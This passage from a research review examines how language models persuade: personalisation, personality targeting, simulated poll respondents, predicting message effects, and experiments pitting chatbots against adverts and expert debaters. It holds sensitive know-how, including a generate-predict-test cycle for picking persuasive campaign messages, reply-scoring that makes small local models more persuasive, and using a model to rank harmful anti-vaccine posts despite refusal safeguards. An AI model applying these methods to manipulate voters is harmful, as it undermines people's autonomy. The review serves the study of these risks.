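- They trained a separate scoring model on the same kinds of information, then had it choose the most promising of 12 or 20 possible replies at each turn.

Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points on average, with a 95% range from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method in any experiment added more than one point. The effect is probably real, since the range excludes zero, but it is small compared with the average persuasive effect of 9.4 points in the same experiments. On these figures, a campaign that stopped personalising its messages would lose about a twentieth of its persuasive effect.

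However, people in the comparison group also talked to the model. The average conversation lasted seven turns, and a person who objects to a policy will often explain why without being asked. The 0.43 points therefore measure only the benefit of having information about someone before the conversation starts. The total benefit of understanding the person, including what the model learns as they talk, could be much greater.

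### Personality and pulse

Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models no personality scores, so they did not directly test personality targeting, the method that made Cambridge Analytica famous. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) came closer in *LLM-Generated Ads*. They asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, for one-line phone adverts aimed at people high in openness or high in neuroticism, and had 400 online workers rate either these or human-written equivalents on a scale from 1 to 5. People high in openness liked the AI-written openness advert more than other people did (4.14 against 3.71) and were more inclined to buy the phone. The neuroticism advert did no better with people high in neuroticism than with others. Their average intention to buy was lower than other people's (3.77 against 4.15), though this could be chance.

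These figures compare different people looking at the same advert. Perhaps people high in openness like phones, or adverts, more than others do. To show that matching works, the researchers would need to find that these people prefer the openness advert to another advert by a wider margin than others do. A second experiment, with 800 participants and newer models, did not target personality. The AI-made adverts used general appeals, such as expert endorsement and popularity, and 59.1% of participants preferred them to adverts made by people.

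Personality changes slowly, but a campaign might also try to respond to a person's reactions from moment to moment. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, November 2026) tested this with a virtual-reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each of the 24 participants had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against opinions they held. In two of these, the chatbot received the measurements, and participants learned about this only halfway through the session.

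While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it did not. Over the whole session, their opinions moved 0.57 points further on a scale from 1 to 7 towards the chatbot's side in the conversations with sensing. That equals about 9.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, far more than Hackenburg and colleagues found for any kind of personalisation. But the 95% range on that scale runs from about 1 point to 18.

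The comparison also has a problem: the chatbot was instructed to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt its arguments only when it had the measurements. It also asked fewer questions in that condition, with about 68% of its replies containing a question mark, compared with 92% without the measurements. So it may have been more persuasive because it made more assertions, regardless of the person's pulse. The researchers could check this by giving the chatbot the same instruction along with another person's heart rate.

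After participants learned about the sensing, the chatbot's advantage in persuasiveness ratings shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, but its advantage in shifting opinions did not clearly shrink. The disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or familiarity might explain the drop in ratings. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon et al., 2025) reports a similar result from three studies, in which political adverts matched to people's personality kept an advantage even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting. Telling the widow why she was getting a message might therefore weaken it less than one would expect.

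### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Matz and colleagues mostly compared matched adverts with mismatched ones, but no competent campaign would deliberately send people the wrong advert. In the example where the groups differ a lot, matched messages beat mismatched ones by 4 points, but the real gain, over the best single message, is only 2 points. Where the groups are more alike, matched messages beat mismatched ones by 0.75 points, three times the real gain of 0.25.

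Small experiments that find an effect also tend to overestimate it, because with 24 participants, or 150 in a group, only a large estimate will be statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues' result is compatible with an effect as small as the one in Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger experiment, which deserves more weight. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly built personalisation into a language model's persuasion.

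The kind of information used to tailor a message may also matter. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that political messages a language model had tailored to people's demographics were no more persuasive than untailored ones. Matz, Teeny and colleagues, in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), reported four studies with 1,788 participants in total, in which messages that ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than unmatched ones. Personality may be more useful for tailoring than age and party. The type of message could also explain some of the difference. Two phones may be much alike, so a one-line advert for one of them depends heavily on tone, which is easy to fit to a personality. A political argument can persuade people with facts that matter to almost everyone, which leaves less for tailoring to add.

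### Whether richer data would help

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, warned against treating their result as final, because they had tried only one model and one way of instructing it. They expected later experiments to find some benefit. The models in all of these experiments are well behind those of late 2026. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, list several reasons why language models might be unusually good at personalisation. The models can pick up cues from a person's writing style, ask questions, remember the answers and return to them over a long series of conversations.

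Better data could make a profile more accurate, but the benefit of accuracy is limited. In the example with similar groups, even knowing exactly who belongs to which group adds only a quarter of a point. For a large gain, the data would have to reveal arguments that work very well on one person and hardly at all on others. Suppose a man opposes the dam because it would flood the cemetery where his parents are buried. No general message will do much to change his mind, but a promise to move the graves might, and a model that had this information could offer it at once.

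The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this may not require a secret file. In their first method, the model started from the person's own explanation of their view, which would probably have mentioned the cemetery, yet the gain was still under a point. One likely reason is that a person who cares about a cemetery will mention it in conversation anyway. If so, limits on collecting personal data would mainly hamper campaigns that rely on adverts and letters, because those campaigns can't ask people questions as they try to persuade them.

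Stored data would matter more for things people do not say or do not know about themselves. The widow would probably not tell a political chatbot that she is lonely, so a campaign would need her late-night posts to find out and to decide when to contact her. None of these experiments gave a model months of someone's private messages or let it choose when to make contact, though a personal assistant that someone has used for years could have the messages and choose the timing. A fair test would give each person in one group a model that had read their own history, and each person in another group a model that had read a stranger's, with the same instructions to both models. Any difference in how much the groups changed their views would then come from accurate knowledge of the person.

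## Knowing the mass and predicting public opinion

A campaign that knows little about any one voter might still predict how the public will react, because errors about individuals partly cancel out in an average. Dubarle's machine was meant to predict reactions this way, from average human psychology. A campaign today would more likely use a language model to estimate what the public thinks now and to predict which message would change that most. Language models have so far been unreliable at measuring opinion but surprisingly good at predicting the effects of messages.

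### Simulated respondents

To simulate a poll, researchers give a language model a survey question and a short description of a person, such as a 58-year-old churchgoing Republican in Ohio. They either ask the model to answer as that person would or record the probability it assigns to each answer. They repeat this for thousands of descriptions that together match the population, then add up the results.

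Argyle and colleagues popularised the method in *Out of One, Many* (2022). They took descriptions of thousands of real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and had a model predict how each one had voted. According to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, the predictions were right 90% of the time. A rule that looked only at party would also do very well, because most Americans who identify with a party vote for it. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) points out that studies of individual answers usually leave out such simple comparisons. The model's training text may also have included the results of those elections.

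Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) describes a harder test. The Center created a "digital twin" for each of several thousand people who had answered one of three surveys between January and April 2026 (*Methodology*, 2026). It gave Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, an extended profile of each person and asked it the same questions. Across nearly 300 questions, the simulated results differed from the human results by an average of 12 percentage points, and the difference exceeded 15 points on about 28% of questions.

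The twins agreed with each other too much. In *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 98% of them thought China gained more than the United States from trade between the two countries, compared with 42% of real people. They were also too sure of themselves. In *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026), they chose "not sure" 4% of the time when opinion questions offered it, compared with 16% for real people. One likely reason is that a model tends to give each simulated person the most likely answer. If 60% of a group hold a view, a model that does this will show the whole group holding it.

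Errors were larger for some groups. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) reports an average error of 16.1 points for Republicans and 15.1 for Black adults, compared with 12.5 for white adults. Some answers look like stereotypes. For example, 97% of the simulated Hispanic adults said they were likely to follow the World Cup, but only 42% of the real ones said so.

The simulation also missed changes in opinion. In *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026), real approval of President Trump fell from 37% in January to 34% in April, while the simulated figure was 46% both times. The average error was also 12 points on more than 120 questions Pew had asked in earlier years, so unfamiliar events explain only part of the error.

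Pew gave the model little time to reason, and stronger models are now available. But the complaint about uniformity is several years old. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (November 2026) traces it through studies from 2023 onwards. The paper also cites a recent finding that a standard statistical method, with no language model, matched the best simulated respondents.

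### Predicting the effect of a message

A campaign choosing between messages needs to know how much each one would raise support. A model can predict this correctly even if it gets the level of support wrong, so the campaign may not need an accurate poll. Suppose a model puts support for a dam at 46% when it is really 34%, and predicts that a message would raise it to 50%. If the message would really raise support to 38%, the model's estimates are both 12 points too high, but the predicted increase of four points is correct.

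In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States, with 476 measured effects and 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond to each experimental text, then compared the simulated groups as they would have compared real ones. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, at least as high as for human forecasters. The predictions were also accurate for experiments not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memory cannot explain the result.

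Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary on the version published in Nature that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. This matters little to someone who only wants to rank messages. But a correlation across 70 experiments on different subjects probably overstates how well the method ranks messages, because predicting which of two experiments on unrelated topics will have the bigger effect is easier than picking the best of twenty appeals for the same dam. In megastudies, which compare many ways of achieving one goal, the correlations were lower, though still similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

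Behaviour outside surveys is harder to predict. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used an automated system that correctly predicted the outcomes of 78% of 276 field experiments from well-known economics papers. It did poorly on experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which come up constantly in politics. Some of the papers may also have been in the models' training data.

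Further training on experimental data helps models predict people's answers. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies left out of the training data, the model's predicted distribution of answers was 26% closer to the human one than before this training, and 13% closer than that of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

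Centaur is an attempt to build a general model of human behaviour. Binz, Akata and colleagues described it in *Centaur*, a 2024 preprint that was published in Nature in 2025. They further trained Llama 3.1, Meta's language model, on Psych-101, a written record of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. According to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), Centaur predicted people's choices better than both the original Llama and psychologists' own specialised models, even on some tasks outside its training data.

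Critics object to calling Centaur a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it is on the way to a unified model of behaviour without cognition, since it proposes no mechanism for how people decide. A campaign could still use its predictions if they stayed accurate, but a model without the right mechanism may fail when conditions change. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (Schlegelmilch and Dome, 2026) found such failures in other methods that use language models to predict behaviour from descriptions of a task. Some predictions that passed the standard checks became wildly wrong under new experimental conditions, and some reversed the true relationship. Centaur was also trained mostly on tasks like choosing between gambles, which are very different from deciding how to vote on a dam.

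### Generate, predict and test

A campaign could combine these abilities in a cycle:

1. A language model writes a hundred different messages in favour of the dam.
2. A model simulates how a representative set of voters would respond to each message, and to no message, and ranks the messages by predicted effect.
3. The campaign tests the ten most promising messages on real people in a randomised experiment.
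4. It uses the results to guide the next batch of messages and to improve the predictor, then starts again.

The saving comes from the second step. With 1,000 people per message, testing all hundred would take 100,000 participants, and testing ten takes 10,000.

The gain from choosing the message with the highest predicted effect depends on how much the messages' true effects differ. Suppose those effects follow a bell curve with an average of 3 points and a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of a hundred messages will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.4 with the true effects, the message with the highest prediction will on average have an effect of 3 + 0.4 × 2.5 × 1 = 4 points. With a correlation of 0.85, it will have an effect of about 5.1 points. But if the standard deviation is only 0.2 points, because most competent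 arguments for the dam work about equally well, even the better predictor will raise the effect only from 3 to about 3.4 points. Writing a thousand messages instead of a hundred adds little, since the best of a thousand is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average.

The test on real people also guards against choosing a message that the model has overrated. The message with the highest predicted effect, out of hundreds, is likely to be one of these. The more messages a campaign generates, the more chances it has to find one that scores well in the simulation but doesn't appeal to voters.

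Errors in the simulated public may also do the most damage where campaigns most need help. People who answer "not sure" are presumably among the easiest to persuade, and the simulation includes too few of them. It also overstates how much the public knows. In Pew's test, 98% of simulated respondents correctly answered that the First Amendment guarantees freedom of the press, compared with 52% of adults. A campaign relying on the simulation could easily misjudge which facts would be new to its audience.

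Even so, a rough ranking can be dangerous. Bickley describes a test of whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to make people less willing to get vaccinated against COVID. A model might refuse to write such posts but still help someone choose the most harmful existing ones. Safeguards that only stop a model from writing propaganda would not prevent this use.

Campaigns are already interested in parts of the cycle. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) presents focus groups of simulated voters as a tool that campaigns are about to adopt. In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, written for the campaign industry, Greenwood (2026) accepts that simulated voters may offer some useful predictions but considers them fundamentally different from people.

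### Predicting an election

An election forecast must estimate the actual level of support for each side, so it can be thrown off by errors that cancel out when a campaign compares messages. It must also account for who turns out and for events before polling day.

Verasight used simulated voters to forecast 14 US Senate races in November 2026. For each state, it drew 1,000 simulated voters from a population matched to the 2024 result and to current party loyalties. GPT-6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, estimated how each would vote, and Verasight fixed the forecasts five weeks before the election. The root-mean-square error in the margin between the two parties, a measure that gives large misses extra weight, was 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day the forecasts were fixed. The simulation picked 9 of the 14 winners, and the polls picked 10.

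Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result, and its own numbers can be read more favourably for the simulation. Both methods erred towards the Republicans, the simulation by 5.7 points on average and the polls by 3.8. Without that lean, the typical errors would have been about 6.0 points for the simulation (the square root of 8.3² − 5.7²) and 5.2 for the polls, which is quite close given that the simulation interviewed nobody. But much of the simulation's accuracy may have come from the 2024 results, so a fair test would also compare it with a forecast that only adjusted those results for the national mood.

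Simulations don't always lean the same way, which makes it harder for forecasters to correct for the lean. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) found a lean in the opposite direction when they simulated voters for the 2026 House elections, giving them invented biographies and exposing some of them to news. The simulation gave Democrats a lead of 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average.

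### A game whose rules change

Dubarle expected this kind of trouble. In the review that Wiener quoted, he explained that the rules of the human game change partly because the players react psychologically to each result. His example was the US presidential election of 1948, when the Gallup poll had Thomas Dewey ahead but Harry Truman won. The example is weaker than he thought, because the usual explanation is that pollsters stopped interviewing too early and chose their respondents badly, so a better poll might have predicted the result.

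His objection covers two problems. Opinion drifts, as Trump's approval did in 2026, and people may react to the prediction itself. A campaign can deal with drift by measuring opinion again, as it does when it tests on real people in every round of the cycle. More data might seem useless when people react to the prediction.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were impossible because people react to them. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts two replies from 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and the other by Herbert Simon. Both argued that a forecaster can, in principle, allow for the reaction and publish a forecast that comes true. Simon's example was an election in which a published forecast makes voters join the winning side or rally to the underdog.

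Suppose 60% would vote for the dam if nobody published a forecast, but each point above 50 in a published forecast keeps enough supporters at home to lower the result by half a point. A forecast of 60% would then be wrong, because it would produce a result of 55%. A forecast of p produces 60 − 0.5 × (p − 50), which equals p when p is about 56.7, so a published forecast of 56.7% would be correct. An accurate forecast always exists if the result changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes.

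Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves a stronger result. Even if the reaction jumps, a forecaster who varies the forecast at random can learn from experience to make predictions that match outcomes on average, often about as easily as when forecasts don't affect the outcome. But such forecasts can be useless. For example, a candidate's supporters might stay at home whenever the forecast is 50% or more, giving a result of 45%, and turn out whenever it is lower, giving 55%. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and 49.9% will be right on average, but each forecast will be about five points off.

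Perdomo also distinguishes predicting an outcome accurately from steering it. In the smoother example, an opponent of the dam could publish a false forecast of 80%, and the result would be 45%. The forecast would be badly wrong but would still defeat the dam. The temptation to do this is real, as Dimock (2026) warned in October in *Why 2026 is an unusually tricky year for polls* that both simulated and entirely fabricated polls were circulating before the midterm elections. The half-point reaction in the dam example is invented, and real voters may react more or less strongly to polls.

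Most campaigns keep their predictions secret, so self-defeating forecasts are rarely a problem for them. Voters react instead to the message, to events and to the other side's reply. A model can therefore predict the average response to a message accurately and still give a campaign little control over the result, if the best message shifts the vote by less than the margin or the rival finds an equally good one.

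### Dubarle's two conditions

Dubarle claimed that stability requires a public either ignorant enough to exploit or willing to defer to a few, and called this "a hard lesson of cold mathematics". He gave no proof, and the replies of 1954 show that a forecast, at least, can be stable without either condition. Controlling the public requires more than a stable forecast, and his conditions are still a useful guide to when control is possible.

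Voters rarely know which messages a campaign tested and dropped, or that a model predicted their reaction, so the campaign has little need to hide its methods from them. Rival campaigns may know, though, and can run the same tests with the same models. Dubarle imagined one skilled player, which fits a state that has silenced its opponents better than it fits a contested election. But people who fear such a state hide their opinions, and censored text is a poor source for a model of what they think.

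Willingness to defer does seem to make people predictable, even in the mild form of party loyalty. But in Pew's simulation, the model did best with the voters a campaign had the least chance of moving. Democrats' approval of Trump barely changed between January and April 2026, from 6% to 5%, and the simulated Democrats came close, at 7% and 8%. Among Republicans, who were reconsidering, approval had fallen from 84% at the start of his term to 69% by April, but the simulated figure was 88%.

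## How far a conversation with an AI shifts opinions

A campaign that can predict the public's reactions gains little unless some message shifts opinions enough to matter. Several large experiments published since late 2025 measured how far a conversation with a language model shifts them. In text, recent models are more persuasive than campaign adverts and skilled human persuaders, though most of the shift disappears within months. Researchers agree less about why. The leading explanation is that models simply supply more facts. If so, the psychological insight at the centre of the old argument would contribute little.

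### Talking compared with reading

Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that personalisation added little, designed their three experiments mainly to learn what makes a model persuasive. Their British participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which argued for a side the researchers had chosen. People in the comparison group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone rated their agreement with a statement about the issue from 0 to 100 before and after. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants had to stay for only two turns to be paid.

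Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. A message by GPT-4.5, then one of OpenAI's newest models, moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 3.6 points more. The message therefore had about two-thirds of the conversation's effect. With the older GPT-4o, a conversation moved people 2.9 points more than a message did.

The extra points may not come from interaction, because a conversation of several turns also contains far more text than a 200-word message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found in two American studies that neither interactive nor customised messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These studies were smaller, so they could have missed a three-point gain. To find out what interaction adds, researchers would have to compare a conversation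 with a text of the same length that makes the same claims.

### Candidates in three elections

People may change their views on a policy more easily than their preference for a candidate. Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues tested candidate preferences in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025). Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the American experiment. Before the 2024 election, 2,306 US citizens said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The researchers then randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued for one of the two. They instructed the chatbot to be positive, respectful and factual, and to acknowledge the person's views. Participants knew that it would try to persuade them. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, add that each conversation had three rounds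 of messages.

*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of traditional adverts tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with 1,530 and 2,118 participants respectively, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. According to Vanguard, David Rand, a senior author of the study, said that roughly one in ten people in Canada and Poland changed their answer when asked how they would vote that day, compared with one in 25 in the United States. He added that people's stated intentions may differ from how they actually vote.

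A likely reason for the smaller American effect is that Americans had already heard most of what a chatbot could tell them about Trump, who was running for president for the third time in a row. Canada's Mark Carney and Poland's Karol Nawrocki were both new to electoral politics, although their main opponents were well known. This explanation would also fit the finding, from the same experiments, that people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade. Americans are not necessarily harder to persuade in general. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift in the whole project came from about 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

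Party loyalty might explain the pattern equally well, since American voters are unusually attached to their parties and neither party was closely associated with psychedelics. The Massachusetts result can't separate party loyalty from familiarity, because the measure was both less partisan and less familiar than the presidential race. It would help to compare chatbots that argue for a famous candidate with chatbots that argue for an obscure one from the same party. If familiarity is the main reason, a model would move opinion most in contests that voters barely follow, such as a referendum on a dam, and least in the presidential race that Harari had in mind.

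### Models against campaign adverts

Lin and colleagues took their figures for adverts from earlier studies of other people. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared adverts and chatbots in the same experiment. They recruited 12,988 people online in August 2025. Part of the experiment concerned whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Some participants watched a video with no political content, some watched a 30 to 60 second advert in which an advocate argued for the policy, and some talked with one of four models. The advert raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the models raised it by 20.3 points on average.

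In the other part, the persuaders argued against a higher minimum wage. A technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page, so the researchers used the result for a similar advert from their previous experiment and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants. By this estimate, the advert moved 5.9% of people and the models moved 13.6%. This comparison is weaker than the one for tuition fees, but it also favours the models. The previous experiment had tested Claude 3.5, an older model from Anthropic, and found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

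These figures look bigger than those of Hackenburg and colleagues partly because they measure something different, the share of people who moved from opposition or indifference to support. Someone who was already close to supporting can make that move after a small change of opinion.

People in this comparison also spent much more time with the models than with the advert. In the median conversation the chatbot wrote 614 words over seven turns, while the advert lasted no more than a minute. The advert may well have shifted opinions more per minute of attention. A campaign can also show an advert to people who would never agree to discuss tuition fees with a chatbot.

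In November 2025 the same researchers tested newer models on 6,157 people. This time the models always argued against the participant's position, and there was no advert. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of participants, GPT-5 15.6%, Google's Gemini 3 14.7% and xAI's Grok 4 11.8%.

### Models against human persuaders

Outperforming a one-minute video is fairly weak evidence of unusual persuasive power. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people who persuade others as a sport or for a living. Participants rated one of ten British policy proposals, then had a text conversation with either a model or a human, without being told which. A comparison group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

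The researchers sought out skilled human opponents. Before the main experiments, they ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the best tenth to take part, alongside 132 ordinary workers as a baseline. They also recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The final group was 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held around 10,000 canvassing conversations. The best persuader in each group except the ordinary workers could win £1,000.

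| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row covers 43 of the debaters, who came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their average rose by one point, which could be due to chance. Even the best human in the first two studies was less persuasive than the AI, with an estimated effect of 9.9 points compared with 13.9.

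The AI lost its lead over the debaters in a condition where the researchers held it to roughly their length and speed. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote about 54 words in 95 seconds. With them, it did no better than the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a 95% range from −1.7 to 1.6. A model that can match champion debaters under their own constraints is still a strong persuader, but its advantage over them came from writing more and writing faster.

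The choice of medium matters because the debaters typed at about 34 words a minute, while most people speak at around 150. The interface also stopped them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. A canvasser on a doorstep has neither handicap, and can also use tone of voice and read the other person's face. The study did not test the models against in-person canvassers.

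A further experiment measured donations of real money. Participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from the same firm, which had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI's advantage therefore extended beyond stated opinions to giving away money, although the sums were small. The AI may have done better partly because the canvassers were again typing rather than speaking to people on the street.

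### How long the shift lasts

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month and found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Vargiu and Nai report that Lin and colleagues, in the United States, found that about a third of the effect remained. For the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 people in September, five to ten months after they had discussed policies. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children were no more generous with a new bonus four and a half months later.

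People who have just spent 15 minutes being argued with may report a change of mind to please the researchers, which would inflate every immediate effect in these studies. They are unlikely to keep this up for ten months, so the remaining 1.9 points probably reflect real persuasion. But the follow-up can't show how much of the original 12.9 points came from a wish to please the researchers and how much was real persuasion that faded.

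### What makes one model more persuasive than another

Hackenburg and colleagues compared models of very different sizes, measured by training computation, and found that each tenfold increase came with an extra 1.6 points of persuasive effect. But size predicted persuasiveness poorly among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 shifted opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), which are probably much larger. In a direct comparison, it also beat the August 2024 version, which is thought to be the same size, by 3.5 points. A change in post-training probably caused this difference, but as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, the company did not make that change to make the model more persuasive.

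The researchers also tried two ways of post-training models to persuade. Training a model to imitate the most persuasive of 9,000 selected earlier conversations made no detectable difference. In the other method, which the personalisation tests also used, a scoring model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener picked the best of at least 12 replies at each turn. Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that openly available models achieved without it. It raised a small version of Meta's Llama from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models of that size can run on a laptop, so a company's restrictions on its own large models would not stop someone from using this method. For commercial models the gain was only 0.6 points, perhaps because their 12 replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

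The models' written instructions also affected how far opinions shifted. The researchers gave each model one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The simplest, which told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, produced a shift of 8.3 points. An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence produced the largest shift, 10.6 points. The next best instruction beat the simplest by 1.4 points.

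Two well-known techniques from political psychology, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did significantly worse than the simplest instruction. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of values the listener already holds, for example by defending an environmental policy to a conservative as patriotic. In deep canvassing, the persuader asks open questions, listens without judging and trades personal stories. Both techniques depend more on understanding the listener than presenting statistics does.

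The researchers counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation, which they call its information density. Instructions that led to more claims were generally more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasive effect. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, including different models and kinds of post-training, and for 75% among the companies' own models.

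The 2026 study found the same pattern in people. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues could predict a group's persuasive effect very well from the logarithm of the number of claims it made, so each doubling adds about the same amount. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation. Coaching reportedly raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies an increase from about 3 to 4.6. Going from 3 to 37 takes about 3.6 doublings, and the AI led the debaters by 4.6 points, so a doubling was worth roughly 1.3 points. A 54% increase should then have added about 0.8 points, close to the one point the debaters actually gained. On this account, coaching helped the debaters by getting them to make more claims, but people can't type fast enough to gain much that way.

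### Quantity of argument or insight into people

All this suggests that the AI's advantage comes mostly from the quantity of its arguments, and little from insight into the listener. Other results support this. Waldron reports that Lin and colleagues' chatbots became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. In the 2026 study, human persuaders said they had relied mainly on stories, the other person's values or open questions in 71% of their conversations, and those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. When the researchers slowed the AI down, people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by almost 12 points, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about 7.

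Instructing models to use information worked very well for Hackenburg and colleagues, but the same instruction had no effect on average when Chen and colleagues gave it to their models. In Chen and colleagues' second study, the results varied widely between models.

| Share of people moved, in percentage points | Told only to persuade | Told to use information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
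| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The gains for Claude and Grok are small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5's loss is more likely to be real, because GPT-4.1 also did worse with the instruction in the first study, falling from 17.1 to 12.7. GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four models without the instruction and the least persuasive with it.

To find out why, Chen and colleagues had one language model read batches of conversations and suggest what the more persuasive ones had in common. They then had another model rate all 4,790 conversations for the ten strategies the first had suggested. Citing named sources and numbers had no detectable relationship with how far people's opinions shifted. Suggesting something the listener could do, such as phoning their representative, was the strategy most strongly linked to larger shifts, and GPT-5 did this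 unusually often when it was free to choose its approach. Most of the strategies that involve attending to the person, such as asking about their situation, answering what they had said or acknowledging their feelings, were also linked to larger shifts, while openly rebutting people was linked to smaller ones.

The ratings can't show whether the psychological tactics changed people's opinions, because a chatbot's tactics also depend on how the listener responds. It is more likely to suggest phoning a representative once the listener has started to agree, and more likely to rebut someone who keeps objecting. The results also conflict less with the 2025 experiments than they seem to. A rating for sources and numbers is different from a count of claims, since a chatbot can make twenty claims without naming a source. Chen and colleagues also used only two issues, both of which Americans have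 argued about for years, and extra facts probably do less where people have heard most of them. Still, telling GPT-5 to pile up facts made it about half as effective, so a campaign shouldn't conclude from the 2025 experiments that this instruction always helps.

A second difficulty is that models may use psychology without being told to. The simplest instruction in the 2025 experiments left a model free to flatter, reassure or tell stories. The failure of deep canvassing shows that ordering a model to follow that script is a bad idea, but not that models persuade without psychological skill. Hackenburg and colleagues also caution that such techniques may work better when humans use them, for instance if people find an AI less empathetic.

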